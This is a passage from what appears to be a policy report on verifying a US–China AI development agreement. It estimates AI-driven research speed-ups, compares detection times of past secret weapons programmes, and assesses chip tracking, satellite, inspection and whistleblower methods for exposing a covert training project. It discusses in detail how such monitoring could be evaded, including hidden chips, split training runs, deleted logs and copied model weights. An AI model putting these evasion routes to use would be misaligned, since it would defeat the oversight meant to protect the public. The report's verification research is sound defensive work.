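Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Zvi, that includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging a project with few chips. A covert project would also want details of what drives the speed-up, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that such details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

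The acceleration is also easier to see in models that the public can't use. Adding the latest internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Zvi thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR's finding deserves more weight because METR saw the internal models, but it covers only one company and a short period. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

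### What speed-up to expect

Today's evidence is consistent with a U of about 1.2 to 3 at a leading company, most likely between 1.5 and 2. The low end comes from OpenAI's survey and the high end from the top of METR's interval. A covert project that started with the same models would probably be in the lower half of the range, because Anthropic and OpenAI achieved their gains with far more chips for agents and experiments than it would have. Its U might be higher if it were even shorter of skilled people than of chips.

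Forecasts for the next few years vary more. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 8%. These forecasts may be too low. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is at or below the bottom of METR's interval.

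IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two, making progress 3 to 6 times as fast (a U of 3 to 6). Davidson and Houlden think a self-accelerating loop would probably produce more than three years of progress in one year, with about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

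Those forecasts assume a leading company's hardware. For a covert project in the next few years, a U of 1 to 3 seems more plausible. A U of 3 to 10 would require AI that can do nearly all the research and learn most of what it needs from small experiments. Whether the project has such AI from the start depends on how advanced the best models are when the agreement begins.

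## How long did past secret weapons programmes stay hidden, and how long did the response take?

The best evidence on detection and response times comes from secret weapons programmes. Iran, Iraq and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and bombs need about 90%. Syria built a reactor that could have made plutonium, the other bomb material. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons at Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug industry.

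| Programme | Start | First private suspicion | Confident identification | Public exposure | Years from start to identification | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, centrifuges and Natanz | 1985 | early 1990s | mid-2002 | August 2002 | 17 | Satellite images, purchases |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 | about 2007 | early 2009 | September 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Syria, Al Kibar | 2001 | 2003 | spring 2007 | April 2008 | 6 | Photographs from inside |
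| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | about 1989 | June 1991 | July 1991 | 9 | Defector, then inspectors |
| North Korea, enrichment | about 1997 | about 1998 | mid-2002 | October 2002 | 5 | Purchases abroad |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | 1974 | 1979 | October 1989 | 1992 | 15 | Defector |

The date of confident identification best marks the end of detection time, because by then a government had evidence it could act on. Several dates are rough. Iran said it decided in 2007 to build Fordow, although satellite images show construction there in 2006, and estimates of when North Korea began its programme differ by several years.

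### What gave them away

Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, report that the United States told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, about Iran's Natanz plant nearly three months before it was exposed publicly. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, is usually credited with exposing the plant, at a Washington press conference on 14 August 2002. The group wrongly called it a fuel production plant, as the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis points out in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007). The programme behind Natanz was much older than the plant. Iran admitted in 2003 that it had been developing centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, for 18 years, according to the Mail & Guardian.

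Al Kibar is the best documented case, because American officials described it step by step in a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). In 2001 they learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrians, and older files then helped them understand similar contacts going back to about 1997. By 2003 they thought the work was probably nuclear, but they didn't know where it was. In 2005 they received information pointing to a region of eastern Syria, searched satellite images, and found a large building near the Euphrates. Syria had hidden the building's shape behind thin outer walls and a false roof, so nobody could tell its purpose from above. In spring 2007 the officials finally obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside, and matched the windows and ducts to the satellite pictures. Finding the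 building took about four years from the first clues, and identifying it took up to two more.

Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre to check declared fuel, while undeclared work continued elsewhere on the site. Western governments noticed suspicious purchases of centrifuge parts in the late 1980s but missed a larger effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. A defector described the electromagnetic programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors then photographed the equipment as Iraqi lorries carried it away. The programme might have stayed hidden for years longer if Iraq had not lost the war and faced intrusive inspections afterwards.

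North Korea's purchases abroad revealed that it had an enrichment programme, but not where it was. American officials confronted the government in October 2002, and five years later they were less sure of the programme's scale than they had been. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern centrifuge hall that was much larger than he had expected. It was at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site, which satellites had been watching for decades.

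The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet it was exposed only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described the network. Western governments had suspected a wider weapons programme after anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed tainted meat. This history weakens MIRI's argument that a covert AI project spread over many sites would soon leak because so many people would know about it. Few people in the Soviet Union could leave or talk to foreigners, and a state that could impose similar controls might keep a large AI project secret for longer than MIRI expects.

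### How long detection took

The six detection times range from 3 to 17 years, with a median of 7.5. About half of that delay came after someone became suspicious. The median time from a programme's start to the first suspicion was about 3.5 years, and the median from suspicion to confident identification was about 4 years.

The median time to detection depends on what counts as the start. American intelligence identified Iran's Natanz plant roughly a year after construction began in about 2001, but the centrifuge programme had by then run for 17 years. Counting Natanz from the start of construction lowers the median to 5.5 years. An AI project that begins with a few researchers and some diverted chips may likewise be years old before it builds anything visible.

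The table omits programmes that nobody ever found, which makes detection look faster than it was. If three more programmes had stayed hidden for good, the median for all nine would be 15 years, twice the median for the six in the table. Some activities ended before anyone noticed them. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran separated small amounts of plutonium in experiments between 1988 and 1992 and ran a laser enrichment programme from 1991 to 2000. It admitted both in October 2003, when inspectors were already in the country because Natanz had been exposed, and without that exposure both might still be secret.

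One way to avoid the problem is to estimate how much could be hidden instead of counting what was found. The National Academies did this for nuclear weapons, making very rough estimates of the largest undeclared stockpile or production effort that might go undetected.

Intelligence services may also have known earlier than they said, which would make the true detection times shorter. Lewis argues in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that American agencies let the exiles take the credit to protect their own sources. Those sources apparently included a member of the Pakistani smuggling network that supplied Iran. After Israel bombed Al Kibar, the United States kept its intelligence secret for seven months to avoid provoking Syria into retaliating, according to The Washington Times (2008).

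But the detection time, as defined here, does not always end when a government secretly learns of a programme. A government that can't show its evidence to allies or the public may be unwilling to act on it. Agencies can also be confidently wrong. In 2003 the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons programmes that no longer existed. A table of real programmes leaves out such false alarms.

### Inspections timed to the bomb

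At declared nuclear sites, inspectors work to deadlines for detecting missing material rather than waiting for a defector. The IAEA bases these deadlines, called timeliness goals, on its estimates of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The goals apply to a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

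| Material | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | days to weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The closer a material is to a weapon, the more often inspectors have to check it. They can check some materials less often in countries where they have found no sign of undeclared work. A goal of checking every month does not guarantee a response before a bomb is built, because metal ready for shaping could become bomb parts in about ten days.

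Negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran started with how much time they wanted to respond. They wanted a breakout time of one year, meaning Iran would need a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and they achieved this by limiting Iran's equipment. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each of Iran's basic centrifuges provided slightly less than one unit a year, and the agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them, enough for one bomb in a little over a year. A large stock of partly enriched uranium would have shortened that time, so the agreement capped the stock at 300 kg.

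This calculation covers only known equipment. For suspected secret sites, the agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access. Earlier rules were much weaker. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report on Iran, until February of that year Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Iran could dig and build at Natanz for well over a year without breaking that rule. A similar rule in an AI agreement would let a state finish a data centre before the others had grounds to complain.

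### After detection

In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detection alone is not enough to deter violations, because a state considering one also asks whether it can discourage, avoid or absorb the reaction. His 1960 RAND Corporation paper, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already divided the possible reactions into world opinion, political measures, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

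Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget, and he thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on reckless ones. He thought even restoring the old military balance would be a weak deterrent, because a cheater would gain if undetected and be no worse off than before if caught. He described this bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The injured states would therefore have to leave the cheater worse off, which would mean accepting higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

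With AI, going back to an unrestricted race may not restore the balance, because the cheater could stay ahead for more than a year. Iklé's argument that the response should do more than restore the balance is therefore stronger for AI than for the nuclear test ban he mainly had in mind.

Brad Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (2001) was somewhat more hopeful. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling disputes, and the UN Security Council had become a court of last resort. Roberts cites an American negotiator who credited sanctions with helping bring North Korea to a deal in the 1990s, but North Korea was probably already enriching uranium in secret when he wrote, which weakens the example. Roberts also saw new obstacles. States rarely enforce a treaty when the cheating doesn't threaten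 them, so Middle Eastern governments cared little about North Korea, and East Asian governments about Iraq. Many allies had also stopped trusting American evidence.

The first of these obstacles would matter less in a deal between the United States and China, because each would feel directly threatened by the other, but neither could easily force the other to stop. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government typically avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the agreement. US relations with Moscow partly support this. In 1983, American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, one of four cases in the institute's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. The Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989. According to Russia Matters, the US State Department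 declared Russia in breach of a treaty on medium-range missiles every year from 2014 to 2017. The United States left that treaty in August 2019, five years after the first declaration.

Israel responded much faster to Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* recounts that the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service briefed the White House in April 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, about five months later. Washington agreed that the building was a reactor but wanted more proof before a strike. It preferred diplomacy, partly because its analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium and so had little confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Syria also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, unlike the United States and China.

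The response to Natanz took far longer. The head of the IAEA planned to visit in October 2002 but got there only in February 2003. Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003, 15 months after the press conference that exposed the site, and resumed it in early 2006. The IAEA's board formally found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, more than two years after the agency's inspectors had listed Iran's failures. Gerami and Goldschmidt link the delay to divisions over the Iraq war. The board had the file sent to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, three and a half years after the exposure, according to a letter from the United Nations (2006).

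### Iran from 2019 to 2025

Iran's later breaches let us measure response time with almost no detection delay, because Iran announced them and inspectors confirmed them within days. The United States had left the 2015 agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits.

| Date | Event | Months since the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Inspectors confirm that Iran's uranium stock is over the limit | 0 |
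| January 2020 | Britain, France and Germany start the agreement's dispute procedure | 6 |
| January 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 20% | 18 |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 60% | 21 |
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance | 71 |
| 13–22 June 2025 | Israel, then the United States, bombs Iranian nuclear sites | 71 |
| 28 August 2025 | The three European states ask for UN sanctions to return | 74 |
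| 27–28 September 2025 | UN sanctions return | 75 |

The negotiators of the 2015 agreement expected the Security Council to act slowly, so they included a rule known as "snapback". If a party to the agreement complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and no veto could block their return. The procedure worked on schedule in 2025. It took about one of the 75 months, and the rest passed before a party decided to begin it.

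The three European governments had reasons to wait. They hoped to revive the agreement, and a return to sanctions might have ended inspections altogether. Iklé had predicted something like this when he wrote that the injured party may not want to endanger long-term policies for the sake of a violation that has already happened. The United States tried to trigger the procedure in 2020, but most of the Council said it had lost the right by leaving the agreement. The Europeans finally triggered it seven weeks before their own right to do so was due to expire.

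Meanwhile Iran came much closer to a bomb. American officials estimated in 2024 that its breakout time, which had been comfortably long in 2019, had fallen to one or two weeks. By May 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran did not hide the breaches that brought it this close.

Military action came a little sooner than the sanctions, although governments disagreed about the grounds for it. According to The Cipher Brief, Israel said it had evidence that Iran was making bomb components, while most intelligence agencies and experts had believed that Iran had not yet decided to build a bomb. The strikes left many facilities standing. Lewis told Salem (2025), in *Analyst*, that he expected Iran to care more about stealth than speed afterwards. Strikes can stop work at known sites but also make hidden sites more attractive.

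The other parties had responded in smaller ways throughout, with American sanctions, sabotage and negotiations, so 75 months is a high estimate of the response time. But none of those measures stopped the enrichment.

### Does the record apply to AI?

A large AI project is in some ways easier to detect than a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges use little electricity, and a determined state can build them itself, as Iran did. Advanced AI chips come from a few factories, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million produced can be traced to the companies that own them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that infrared satellites may detect it.

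High power demand does not guarantee discovery, however. Iraq's electromagnetic method used enormous amounts of electricity, yet outsiders missed it for nine years. The power needed for a given amount of computation also falls, since newer chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Al Kibar was under construction for six years, while the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, leaving outsiders much less time to notice.

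Biopreparat may be a better guide to secret AI training than the nuclear cases because lawful civilian work used the same kind of equipment. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, just as a data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Inspectors can locate either facility in satellite images, but that doesn't establish what it is being used for.

Software development is also harder to trace afterwards than nuclear work. Iran denied that it had ever tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors got full access only after months of requests. In August 2003 they took samples and found particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. Iran admitted the tests that October. A training run leaves no such physical residue, and its owner can delete the logs and use the chips for something lawful the next day.

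The historical detection times also come from weaker arrangements than those now being discussed for AI. Iran, Iraq and North Korea had accepted inspections mainly of declared nuclear material, and the Soviet Union had signed a biological weapons treaty that provided for no inspections. An agreement that required chips to be counted from the first day and funded a serious search might lead to detection in much less than 7.5 years.

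Detection and response would have to be faster for AI. At historical speeds, a median detection time of 7.5 years plus a response of 5 to 75 months comes to roughly 8 to 14 years. Such delays were often tolerable with nuclear weapons because the programmes were also slow. Iraq had no bomb after nine years, and Iran had none 17 years after it started work on centrifuges. AI has been moving much faster. Fordow, the quickest of the six cases to be detected, took three years to find. If outsiders kept publishing methods that raised algorithmic efficiency sixfold a year, a covert project with 0.5% of the research hardware the frontier had at the start could match the frontier's original effective compute in about three years.

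A late response also achieves less against software. Israel destroyed the Al Kibar reactor before Syria had loaded any fuel, which eliminated Syria's only known route to plutonium. A finished AI model fits on a few storage drives, and its owner can copy it before anyone finds the data centre. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, concludes that if an agreement detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been copied, it provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training and consequences agreed in advance. Iran's case suggests that, even with agreed consequences, it can take six years before a government is willing to trigger them.

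## How soon could intelligence and inspections expose a hidden AI project?

Wasil and colleagues say verification should give warnings early, before a violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliably, so that few violations go undetected. Their 2024 survey sorts ten methods by the permission they need. Satellites and spies need none, inspectors need access to buildings, and monitoring devices in chips need an agreement about how manufacturers build the chips.

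*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups similar methods into six "layers". Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. The human layers could give some assurance with little preparation, but a cheater could probably get around the technical ones until research is much further along.

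Researchers have estimated when these methods would be ready much more often than how quickly they would expose a project. The two can be very different. Spies are available today but may need ten years to find anything, while a tracking device that is years from completion might, once built, raise an alarm within a day.

### Chip records and location reports

Auditors can compare the number of chips made with the number they can find. *How to Catch a GPU* could not immediately trace 4.5 million chips to an owner, but expects that further work could trace many of them, leaving about a million untraced. That is 5% of all chips produced, more than three times the share that Plan A expects to escape its auditors. It also gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. In a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the author guesses that between 10,000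 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, but admits that nobody knows.

Any gap between the chips on record and the chips auditors can find would appear once they finished the first inventory, perhaps within a year. But a gap would appear even if nobody were cheating, because owners lose chips, throw them away and resell them without paperwork. It also wouldn't reveal where the missing chips are. Records work better for new chips. Inspectors could put cameras in the factories and count parts at several stages of production, including defective ones, so they might detect a diversion at the next count.

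Chips could also report their own location by answering messages from servers around the world, either directly or through a small processor beside them. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. If a chip moved or stopped answering, inspectors could know within days. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key with which a chip signs its answers could fake its location. Existing chips would also need extra hardware, and a state that hid chips before the agreement would not bring them in to have it fitted. Although this is the fastest method of detection, it is therefore nearly useless against those hidden chips, which matter most at the start.

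### Satellites and electricity

Large data centres need cooling equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the capacity of American sites from satellite images, building permits and hardware specifications. When Epoch AI checked such estimates, they were almost exactly right at the two sites where it knew the true cooling capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had some other figure for comparison.

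This is one of the few real tests of any method here, but it measured how well analysts can judge the size of known sites. The sites' owners had applied for permits and often announced their plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even public lists of ordinary data centres vary in completeness and accuracy. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers.

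Electricity data can narrow the search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Ten megawatts would run roughly 7,700 H100s, so a covert project with hundreds of thousands of chips on one site would be among the larger consumers on most grids. But a state could generate its own power, and many lawful factories use as much electricity.

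*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 H100e, or even 100,000, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. An openly built site would probably attract attention within months of construction starting. A disguised one might take years to identify, as Syria's reactor did even after analysts had found the building.

### What inspectors can check

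Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites to check that none leave. If they visited every six months and always noticed a missing rack, they would discover the loss after three months on average. They could also stay permanently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests placing auditors inside AI companies and notes that every American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors.

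An inspector cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training spread over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

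One way to detect hidden training is to check how chips spend their computing time. The owner declares every job its chips have done, and the verifier repeats a sample to check that the results match. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the chips' time, too little remains for a forbidden training run. The verifier needs the owner's code and data to repeat a job, so both sides would have to trust the data centre where this happens, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

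Another approach limits what chips can do, so inspectors need to know less about the work being done on them. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

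Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study how to detect a developer who splits a large training run into pieces that each look harmless. They propose that cloud companies identify their customers, record how each job uses the hardware, and share this information with each other. They would consider the method successful if it made a forbidden run that normally takes about 100 days take at least three years. They argue for the method without testing it on real cloud data, and they assume that cloud companies cooperate. If a state controlled its own cloud companies, foreign inspectors would need to check the records.

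An agreement can give inspectors the right to demand entry to an undeclared site at short notice, known as a challenge inspection, but they depend on a tip from someone else to know where to look.

### People who know

Insiders can reveal what a project is for, which satellites cannot. Wasil and colleagues cite the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one 2016 case, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million after three people exposed misuse of customer funds there, and the three received $83 million. They had legal protection in their own country, but a researcher in a covert state project might be charged with treason. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear", because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

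Regular interviews would help if the state stopped its employees from contacting foreigners. Verifiers could also track the most valuable researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. The post's guess is that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to a third of its present rate without the best 500. If 30 of those 500 stopped appearing at their usual jobs, verifiers might notice within months, long before any model was finished. Tracking researchers loses its value as AI takes over the research, because a covert project would then need fewer well-known researchers.

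Espionage requires no agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. The best guide to how long they take to expose a project is the record of secret weapons programmes, where confident identification took between 3 and 17 years. A government that made AI its top intelligence priority should be faster.

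| Method | What it can reveal | When it could start | Rough delay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Missing chips, but not their location | Now, with access to company records | Up to a year for the first inventory |
| Location reports | A registered chip that moves or goes silent | After years of research | Days, but never for unregistered chips |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites | Now | Months for an open site, years for a disguised one |
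| Inspections of declared sites | Removed chips, and later forbidden computations | Now for counting, 2 to 5 years for computations | Half the interval between visits |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | The purpose of a project | Within about a year | Months to many years |
| Espionage | Anything an insider knows | Now | Years |

The starting dates are researchers' judgements. The delay for espionage is based on an analogy with weapons programmes, and the other delays are rough inferences from how each method works. Nobody has tested any of these estimates on a hidden AI project.

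### Chips or buildings?

Researchers disagree about whether to look for chips or the data centres that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours chips. A covert data centre may be hard to detect, and distributed training could let many small data centres act as one. Chips are closer to the activity that the agreement restricts, and they come from a few companies that inspectors can watch.

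Others are more optimistic about finding data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes them as "costly to conceal", after Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. But Amazon had never tried to hide those facilities, and almost all the evidence that data centres are easy to spot comes from companies with no reason to hide them.

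Chip tracking, by contrast, should work well once inspectors control the factories, but it depends on a good first inventory, and estimates of how many chips smugglers have already moved differ by hundreds of thousands. The supply chain is therefore the better place to look for chips made after the agreement, but inspectors will probably find chips that were already missing only by spotting the building that houses them, noticing its power use or hearing from someone who knows about them. The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records with power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

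### Suspicion and proof

Most of these methods first produce evidence too weak for a government to act on. A gap in the chip records may mean that somebody is cheating, and an unexplained building with a large power supply gives inspectors a place to look. Photographs of undeclared chips inside it would prove a breach, but showing that the chips were training a forbidden model would require a witness, a document or a computer log.

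Plan A's estimate of hidden computing power uses a demanding standard, "unambiguous evidence". American officials could be almost certain that a project existed and still lack such evidence. They could act earlier on a strong suspicion, but they would then accuse more innocent states.

An agreement can be worded so that inspectors need less proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that it could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. If guards turned inspectors away from a building, the inspectors would then not have to prove what was inside. With a short deadline for access, this rule could cut the time between suspicion and actionable evidence from years to weeks.

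A state might have an honest reason to refuse an inspection. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and no government wants foreign inspectors in its intelligence headquarters. Exempting such places from the agreement would make them obvious sites for a covert project. Without an exemption, the parties would have to decide whether each refusal meant cheating or ordinary secrecy, and a government that wanted to save the agreement might prefer to believe it was secrecy.

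### Why most alarms would be false

When many sites are innocent and few are guilty, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that verifiers screen 500 large data centres every year and that one of them is cheating. The screening flags the guilty site with a probability of 90%, roughly the rate that nuclear inspectors aim for, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. It also wrongly flags 5% of the innocent sites. The verifiers can expect

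500 × 5% ≈ 25 false alarms and 0.9 true ones,

so only about 3.5% of the alarms are right. If there is just a one-in-ten chance that any site is cheating, the figure falls to about one in 280. And a covert project may not be in a known data centre at all. Analysts would then have to screen thousands of factories and warehouses, and would get many more false alarms.

Investigating alarms can take months. Suppose screening raises 26 alarms on the same day, one of which is a real violation, and four teams each need two months to investigate an alarm. They finish the list after 14 months. If they take the alarms in random order, they confirm the real violation after seven or eight months on average.

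The verifiers could investigate only sites flagged by two separate tests. If the tests have the same error rates as before and err independently, both will flag about one innocent site a year, and around 39% of the alarms will be correct. But the chance of flagging the guilty site falls from 90% to 81%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an aluminium smelter that looks suspicious in power data is likely to look suspicious in infrared images too.

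How urgently a team must check an alarm depends on how far a hidden project could have advanced. A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses a supervised "shadow" project, which would use as many chips as a cheater might have and show what that many chips can achieve. Its author is undecided about the idea because the shadow project might itself create the dangerous AI that the agreement is meant to prevent.

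### A simple model of detection

In the simplest model, a covert project runs the same risk of discovery every month, however long it has already lasted. If h is that monthly risk, the probability that the project is still hidden after t months is

S(t) = e^(−ht).

Half of all projects are still hidden at the median detection time. For a median of 24 months, therefore,

h = ln(2) / 24 ≈ 0.029,

or about 2.9% a month. Such a project stays hidden for 12 months with a probability of 71%, and for 48 months with a probability of 25%. One in ten lasts more than six and a half years. The table compares this with other medians, including the 7.5 years from the record of weapons programmes.

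| Median detection time | Monthly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.8% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 24 months | 2.9% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 48 months | 1.4% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 90 months | 0.8% | 91% | 83% | 69% |

A median detection time of 24 months would be very fast by historical standards, but a cheater who needed only a year would still have a better than two-in-three chance of finishing undetected. To expose nine out of ten projects within two years, verifiers would need a nearly 10% chance of detecting each project every month, which implies a median detection time of about seven months.

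The 24-month median has to include the time investigators spend turning suspicion into evidence. If 24 months were only the median time to the first suspicion, and investigators then always needed six more months to gather evidence, the project's chance of lasting 12 months without being exposed would rise from 71% to 84%.

The best argument for using several mediocre detection methods at once is that, in this model, the monthly chances of independent methods add. If four methods each have a median detection time of eight years, each has a 0.72% chance of detecting the project in a given month. Together they have a monthly chance of 2.9%, which gives a median of two years.

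The methods are rarely independent. A police state that can silence whistleblowers is also good at catching spies and restricting interviews. A small project is harder to find by every method, since it needs fewer people and less power and leaves fewer chips unaccounted for. If all four methods failed against the same well-run projects, the other three would add nothing to the first, and the chance of staying hidden for two years would be 84%, compared with 50% if the methods were independent. The actual chance is probably between those two figures.

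Methods can also help one another. A spy's tip can help analysts choose which satellite images to study, as happened with Syria's reactor. Two sources that each seem hopeless alone can lead to a discovery together. However, the second often has to wait for the first, and the simple sum ignores that delay.

A constant monthly chance of discovery is a simplification. The chance is probably high while builders are at work and staff are disappearing from their old jobs, and lower afterward. Nobody will know how good the search is, either. Suppose the median time to discovery is equally likely to be 12 months or 90 months. If a covert project exists and two years pass without a discovery, the probability that the median is 90 months rises from 50% to 77%. A long period without a discovery may therefore mean that nobody is cheating, or that the verifiers are bad at finding cheaters.

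### Building the missing tools

Much of the recent technical work aims to monitor data centres without replacing their chips. One option is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory contents with the work its owner declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing hardware.

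*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries data between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data passing through. Auditors can later demand the original data, confirm that it matches the fingerprint, and have a secure facility check it for violations. This is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through those wires, so guards would still have to control what people carry out of the building.

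Cankaya's progress report on similar work, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes broad agreement on a first usable product. The owner would declare its workloads, and the other side would check them using both devices installed in the data centre and a small separate cluster with limited outgoing data. Neither country would have to trust the other's chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of several billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the price of each new data centre.

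These estimates are shorter than Harack and colleagues' five years, partly because they cover only the time needed to develop a working device. States would then have to manufacture it, let rivals try to break it, and install it in hundreds of buildings. Much of the organisation needed for this has only been proposed. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a public-private consortium, test hardware, prize competitions and a first fully verifiable data centre.

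All these tools monitor known sites, so they would help against hidden ones mainly by freeing inspectors and intelligence officers to look elsewhere. In its *Plan A* research agenda, the AI Futures Project puts more hope in two "AI Silver Bullet" technologies for finding hidden sites, reliable lie detectors and AI systems that audit confidential information. An AI auditor that both governments trusted could read everything at a secret military site and report only whether it had found a violation. Governments could then no longer refuse an inspection on the legitimate ground that it would expose military secrets. A lie detector would let officials show that they knew of no covert project, although a state could try to keep anyone who did know from being tested.

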